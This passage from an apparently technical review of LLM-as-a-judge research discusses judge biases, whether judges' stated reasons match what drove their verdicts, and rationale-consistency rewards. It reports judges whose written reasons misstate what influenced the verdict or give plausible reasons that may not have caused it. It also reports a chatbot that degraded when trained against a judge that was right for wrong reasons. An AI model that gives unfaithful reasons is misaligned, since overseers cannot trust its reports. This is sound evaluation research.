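| Judge | Basic prompt | Step-by-step analysis before the verdict |
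|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Four of the five judges shifted towards the longer answer, but only GPT-4o and Claude shifted much, and Llama's change amounts to a single verdict. But the same prompt reduced Claude's preference for answers with headings and bullet points from 0.68 to 0.49 and raised its agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 65.2%. Step-by-step analysis can weaken one bias while strengthening another, so developers have to test for each.

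Reasoning and warnings may not help with other cues either. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined judges that had access to scores from earlier evaluations. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect of those scores, but the test covered only one model on one task.

### What the guided prompt actually asked for

The text of *Faithful or Fabricated?* describes the guided prompt as requiring notes and scores on each criterion before the verdict, but the printed prompt does not require them. It instructs the judge to evaluate on the four criteria, then specifies two output fields, "verdict" followed by "explanation".

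If the researchers used the printed version, the guided judges gave their verdicts without writing an analysis first. The names of the criteria could still have affected those verdicts, as G-Eval's list of steps could, but the padding result would be evidence about naming criteria in a prompt rather than reasoning through them. Soumik's prompt did require analysis before the verdict, so his results are better evidence about written steps.

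The paper describes Proof-Before-Preference as three turns, but the printed template runs the instructions together and ends with the same two output fields, with no field for notes or scores. Someone repeating the experiment would have to decide whether to use separate calls and whether later calls should still include the summaries and labels.

### Stable verdicts and faithful reasons

The researchers use stability as a practical substitute for faithfulness, which they consider too hard to test directly. They call a judge cue-invariant if

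P(verdict | texts, labels) = P(verdict | texts)

and if measurable features of its explanation also stay the same on average. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations.

Neither stability nor faithfulness guarantees the other. A judge that always prefers the longer summary and praises its accuracy will ignore author labels, but its stated reason is false. A judge that writes "I chose summary 1 because a language model wrote it" may be faithful, but it fails the stability test.

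Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests based only on a model's outputs measure whether its explanations are consistent with its other outputs, not whether they are true. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends such tests by arguing that if changing an input changes the output, the experimenter learns that the output depends on that input and can check whether the explanation reflects this. That defence works best when the verdict changes. An unchanged verdict shows only that one label had no visible effect on one pair, so any other influence remains possible. Most of the good results for Proof-Before-Preference are unchanged verdicts.

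The measurements of the explanations are hard to interpret. When the verdict stayed the same under new labels, the reported distance between the old and new explanations was 0.75 to 0.81. The formula is (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so these values require a similarity of −0.5 or lower, which would be very unusual for two texts about the same pair of summaries. The researchers also define a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the reported values may be that share instead.

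A judge may not follow the evidence it writes down. The judges Xu tested often ruled against items on their own lists. Proof-Before-Preference adds an intermediate score that a reader can compare with the notes. This makes such contradictions easier to spot but does not prevent them.

### Separating quotations from separate turns

Unlike the guided prompt, Proof-Before-Preference requires notes, quotations, numerical scores and a ranking that cites the notes, and it divides the work into turns. Any of these differences could account for its stability.

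Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing quoting alone in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. Their judge works through a fixed checklist and cites passages from the text for its decisions, and a program checks the citations. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing the citations and checks lowered agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) from 0.708 to 0.683 on essays and from 0.398 to 0.374 on summaries. Agreement also fell on the other two collections, but most of the drops were about as large as the standard errors. Hong and colleagues removed the citations only in tests of agreement, so their results don't show whether quoting makes a judge less susceptible to labels or padding.

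A direct comparison would need four versions of the prompt:

| | All steps in one call | A separate call for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Notes without quotations | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Notes with quotations | Version 3 | Version 4 |

All four versions would use the same criteria and scoring scale, allow ties and put the verdict last. Comparing the rows would isolate the effect of quoting, and comparing the columns that of separate calls. The scoring call should receive the same texts and labels in every version. Otherwise, separate calls might help only because they hide the labels. An experimenter could then test hiding the labels from the scoring call.

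The pairs should include some in which one summary is known to be better and some in which the two are nearly equal. A useful version would keep its verdict when the labels change and still choose the better summary. A judge that always answers "tie" meets only the first requirement.

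## Right verdicts given for the wrong reasons

A judge can misreport what influenced its verdict, as when a date label changes the verdict and the judge never mentions the date. Separately, its rationale can fail to identify what is wrong with an answer. If a judge picks 48 km/h over 50 km/h in the car question because the 48 km/h answer has shorter sentences, and says so, its rationale is faithful but doesn't identify the error in the other answer.

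A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so in pairwise judging it is easy to overlook an error the judge missed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that models almost never solved a mathematics problem correctly through invalid reasoning. When the same kinds of model acted as judges, they often picked the better answer but gave a flawed critique. This happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason.

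### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of people's reasons a judge also identifies. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and partner universities, took 1,000 answer pairs that people had commented on. GPT-5 split the comments into points that each named one specific problem with an answer, and dropped vague remarks and duplicates. The remaining pairs had three to seven points each, averaging 4.4.

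The judge lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. A second model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 (missing, contradicted or only vaguely touched) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" can't match several at once. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points recovered:

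rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ (sum of match scores for a pair / number of human points for that pair)

where N is the number of pairs. If a pair has four human points and the judge's reasons match them at 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, the pair contributes 1.75/4, or about 0.44. The verdict does not enter the formula.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human annotators preferred answer B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini. Their reasons had little in common:

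| Human point | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Found | Missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an ad | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Found | Missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Found | Missed |
| Share recovered | 3/4 | 0/4 |

Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly separated options and its heading, which describes the ads as under 100 characters. The last reason resembles the hollow check in the car example, because o3-mini relied on the heading instead of counting the characters.

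The human points are also open to dispute. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters with their hashtags, but all four fit without them, so the second and third points partly describe the same fault. The user also never said that the limit was in characters. If it was in words, A kept to it, and o3 got credit for making the same mistake as the humans.

Across all pairs, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4, or fewer than two points on a typical pair. The limit of five reasons explains little of this low score, since it matters only for pairs with six or seven points.

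Wang and colleagues call the fault "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The measure compares two lists of reasons and doesn't test for a hidden goal or an intent to deceive. The shallow reasons in o3-mini's output may be the ones it actually used.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

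To make reasons count in training as well as verdicts, Wang and colleagues multiplied two rewards:

reward = reward for reasons × reward for verdict

The judge earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for reasons depends on how many human points the judge recovers and how early it lists them. At each matching reason, the program calculates the fraction of reasons listed so far that match. It then adds up these fractions and divides by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match. The reward for reasons is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36.

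Because the rewards multiply, a correct guess with no matching reason receives no reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead adds a bonus for a sound critique to the reward for a correct verdict, so a lucky guess still receives the verdict reward. The Qwen team also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The table compares training on verdicts alone with training on both, using the same starting models and procedure. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect subtle differences in content when the style of the answers varies.

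| Judge | RM-Bench: verdicts only → both | JudgeBench: verdicts only → both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% → 86.7% | 70.0% → 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% → 87.1% | 75.7% → 82.0% |

The JudgeBench gains are more convincing because the benchmark's labels reflect objective correctness, so a judge could not have achieved those gains just by learning what annotators like to comment on.

The reasons changed more than the verdicts did. Rationale consistency was 0.25 before training, 0.21 after training on verdicts alone and 0.37 after training on both verdicts and reasons. Training on verdicts alone raised the share of reasons in which the judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other from about 18% to 62%. Training on both cut that share to 0.05%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge stops checking evidence because checking takes extra work and does little to raise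 a reward based only on verdicts.

Some of the rise to 0.37 probably comes from familiarity with one group of annotators, since the training and test comments came from the same collection. On creative writing, which other people annotated, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, though training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.17.

### Reasons that people leave out

A judge can lose points for giving a valid reason that no annotator mentioned. The comments come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Each annotator justified a preference in one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words, which leaves little room for a fifth or sixth fault. The collection excludes pairs with large disagreements, partly because annotators might have overlooked something important. GPT-5 was then instructed to keep only problems, so a judge gets no credit for recognising a strength that people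 also praised.

The measure is also lenient because it counts the human points a judge recovers but does not subtract for false reasons. A judge could recover three of four points, invent two faults and still score 0.75.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a less demanding standard, counting how often a correct verdict came with a rationale that missed the decisive reason in a reference explanation, which they call spurious correctness. For pairs from the same collection, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations from the human comments and then checked the judges' rationales against them. GPT-5 in thinking mode missed the decisive reason in only 11.7% of its correct verdicts, although GPT-5 was among the models that scored near 0.4 on the Qwen team's measure. A consistency of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of correct verdicts rest on the wrong reasons, because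 a judge can find the main fault and leave out several smaller ones.

This measure also shows an effect of thinking that accuracy hides:

| Judge | Accuracy: without → with thinking | Correct verdicts that miss the decisive reason: without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.5% → 76.0% | 20.5% → 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% → 79.9% | 15.7% → 12.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.8% → 72.5% | 44.8% → 34.9% |
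| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% → 77.5% | 24.9% → 29.5% |

With thinking, accuracy barely changed for any of the four models, but three of them found the decisive reason more often, while DeepSeek-V3.2 found it less often.

Training on verdicts alone again made reasons worse, raising Qwen3-14B's rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both verdicts and reasons lowered it to 29.2%. Verdict-only training made almost no difference with the smaller Qwen3-8B.

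Wrong reasons matter most when a judge's verdicts train another model, because that model can learn to produce whatever the judge actually rewards. Lai and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of two judges that had nearly equal accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. RRM-32B had missed the decisive reason in 59.0% of its correct verdicts. The two judges differ in other ways too, so these runs can't prove that the wrong reasons caused the difference in results.

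Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, rate rationales without using human reasons, because a rationale may differ from a reference explanation and still be valid, or resemble one while relying on unsupported claims. Their program rates a rationale from 0 to 1 on three qualities: whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important differences between the answers, and whether its findings support the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the three ratings multiplied together, so a rationale that covers no important differences scores 0. Ratings of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.56, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70, so true remarks do less to make up for a missed fault.

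The judge's training data included pairs of rationales that reached the same correct verdict but differed in quality. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders from 39.1% to 42.6%, and the share on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. The judge could not learn which answer was right from the extra pairs, so their benefit must have come from the reasons. But a language model lists the important differences, and it can miss a fault just as an annotator can.

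### Another model does the matching

Wang and colleagues repeated their measurements with DeepSeek-R1 in place of the Qwen model that had compared the lists. The judges' scores hardly changed, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would mean that one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). The ranking therefore doesn't depend on which of these two models does the matching, but individual matches could still be wrong, since both models could be too generous in the same way.

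One of the paper's examples of a match looks generous. A user asked how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and a human faulted the first answer for omitting a specific option. The judge wrote that this answer failed to mention that imports might need manual adjustment. The paper counts the two criticisms as a match, though they describe different omissions.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' classifications of 49 critiques with labels the researchers had assigned. When the models counted how many human points each critique recovered, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 46 correctly, GPT-5-mini 40 and GPT-4o-mini 37. Without the human comments, they classified 36, 24 and 13 correctly. The choice of model therefore affects how individual critiques are classified, and even a strong model does better with the human reasons.

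### Planting the error

Test builders don't have to guess the right reason for a verdict if they plant a known error in one answer. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 2,092 questions in medicine, law, science and other subjects. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation, then wrote a rival version with one planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification.

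The resulting profile reports a judge's accuracy separately for each kind of error. It also measures whether correct verdicts stay the same when style, length or position changes. Its eighth measure, rationale quality, is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale names the planted error, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rationale fails if it only calls one answer "more accurate" or names some other fault.

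Seven judges, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed this test in 622 of 700 sampled rationales, or 89%. That is far above 0.4, but the task is much easier because the answers are only a few sentences long and the judge has to find one fault instead of three to seven.

On 245 harder pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the error in 83.3% of its correct verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.4%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 50% to 100% for Pro and from 11% to 78% for Flash, so the gap may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with samples of only six rationales for Pro and nine for Flash.

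Rationale quality can also flatter a weak judge, because it ignores wrong verdicts. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.0% on the harder pairs but was right on only about 27% of them. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the two figures to estimate how often a judge is right and names the error:

| Judge | Correct verdicts that name the error | All pairs judged correctly with the error named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 20.3% |
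| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 76.9% |

Both the judges and the model that checked their rationales had trouble with missing qualifications. In a separate set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but was right on only 36.7% of the 30 pairs with a missing qualification. One person reviewed 120 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rationale checks and agreed with 110. In all ten disagreements, the model had rejected a rationale that the person accepted, and six of these involved omissions. The measured rationale quality may therefore be slightly too low, although the reviewer knew the model's decisions and may have agreed with them too readily.

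Checking whether a judge's rationale mentions the planted error is a reliable test only if there is no other error. If GPT-4o accidentally added a second mistake, a judge that cited only the second would fail the test despite giving a valid reason.

### Good reasons that may not have mattered

A judge can give the same reasons as humans even if those reasons did not cause its verdict. For example, a judge that chooses an answer because of its position can still support the choice with accurate remarks, so its rationale consistency could be perfect. Training that rewards matching reasons could make this harder to detect, since the judge would learn to write convincing reasons regardless of what determined its verdict.

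Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to add or remove an important fault, then checked whether the judge's rationale changed to match.

| Judge | Rationale updated: before → after training | Outdated claim repeated: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% → 88.9% | 34.0% → 11.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.2% → 93.4% | 30.5% → 7.3% |

After training, the judges were much less likely to repeat a criticism that no longer applied, so their written reasons depended on what the answers contained. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how the judges reached their verdicts. A judge could update its description of an answer and still choose between answers by their position.

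Testing whether a judge's stated reason produced its verdict would require pairs of answers in which the named fault should decide the outcome. In the car example, an experimenter could correct the first answer from 50 to 48 km/h, fix its working and leave everything else alone. If the judge rejected the original answer because it averaged the speeds, that objection should disappear and the verdict should often change to a tie. If the judge rejects the corrected answer just as firmly, now citing a different fault, the original reason probably had little to do with the verdict.
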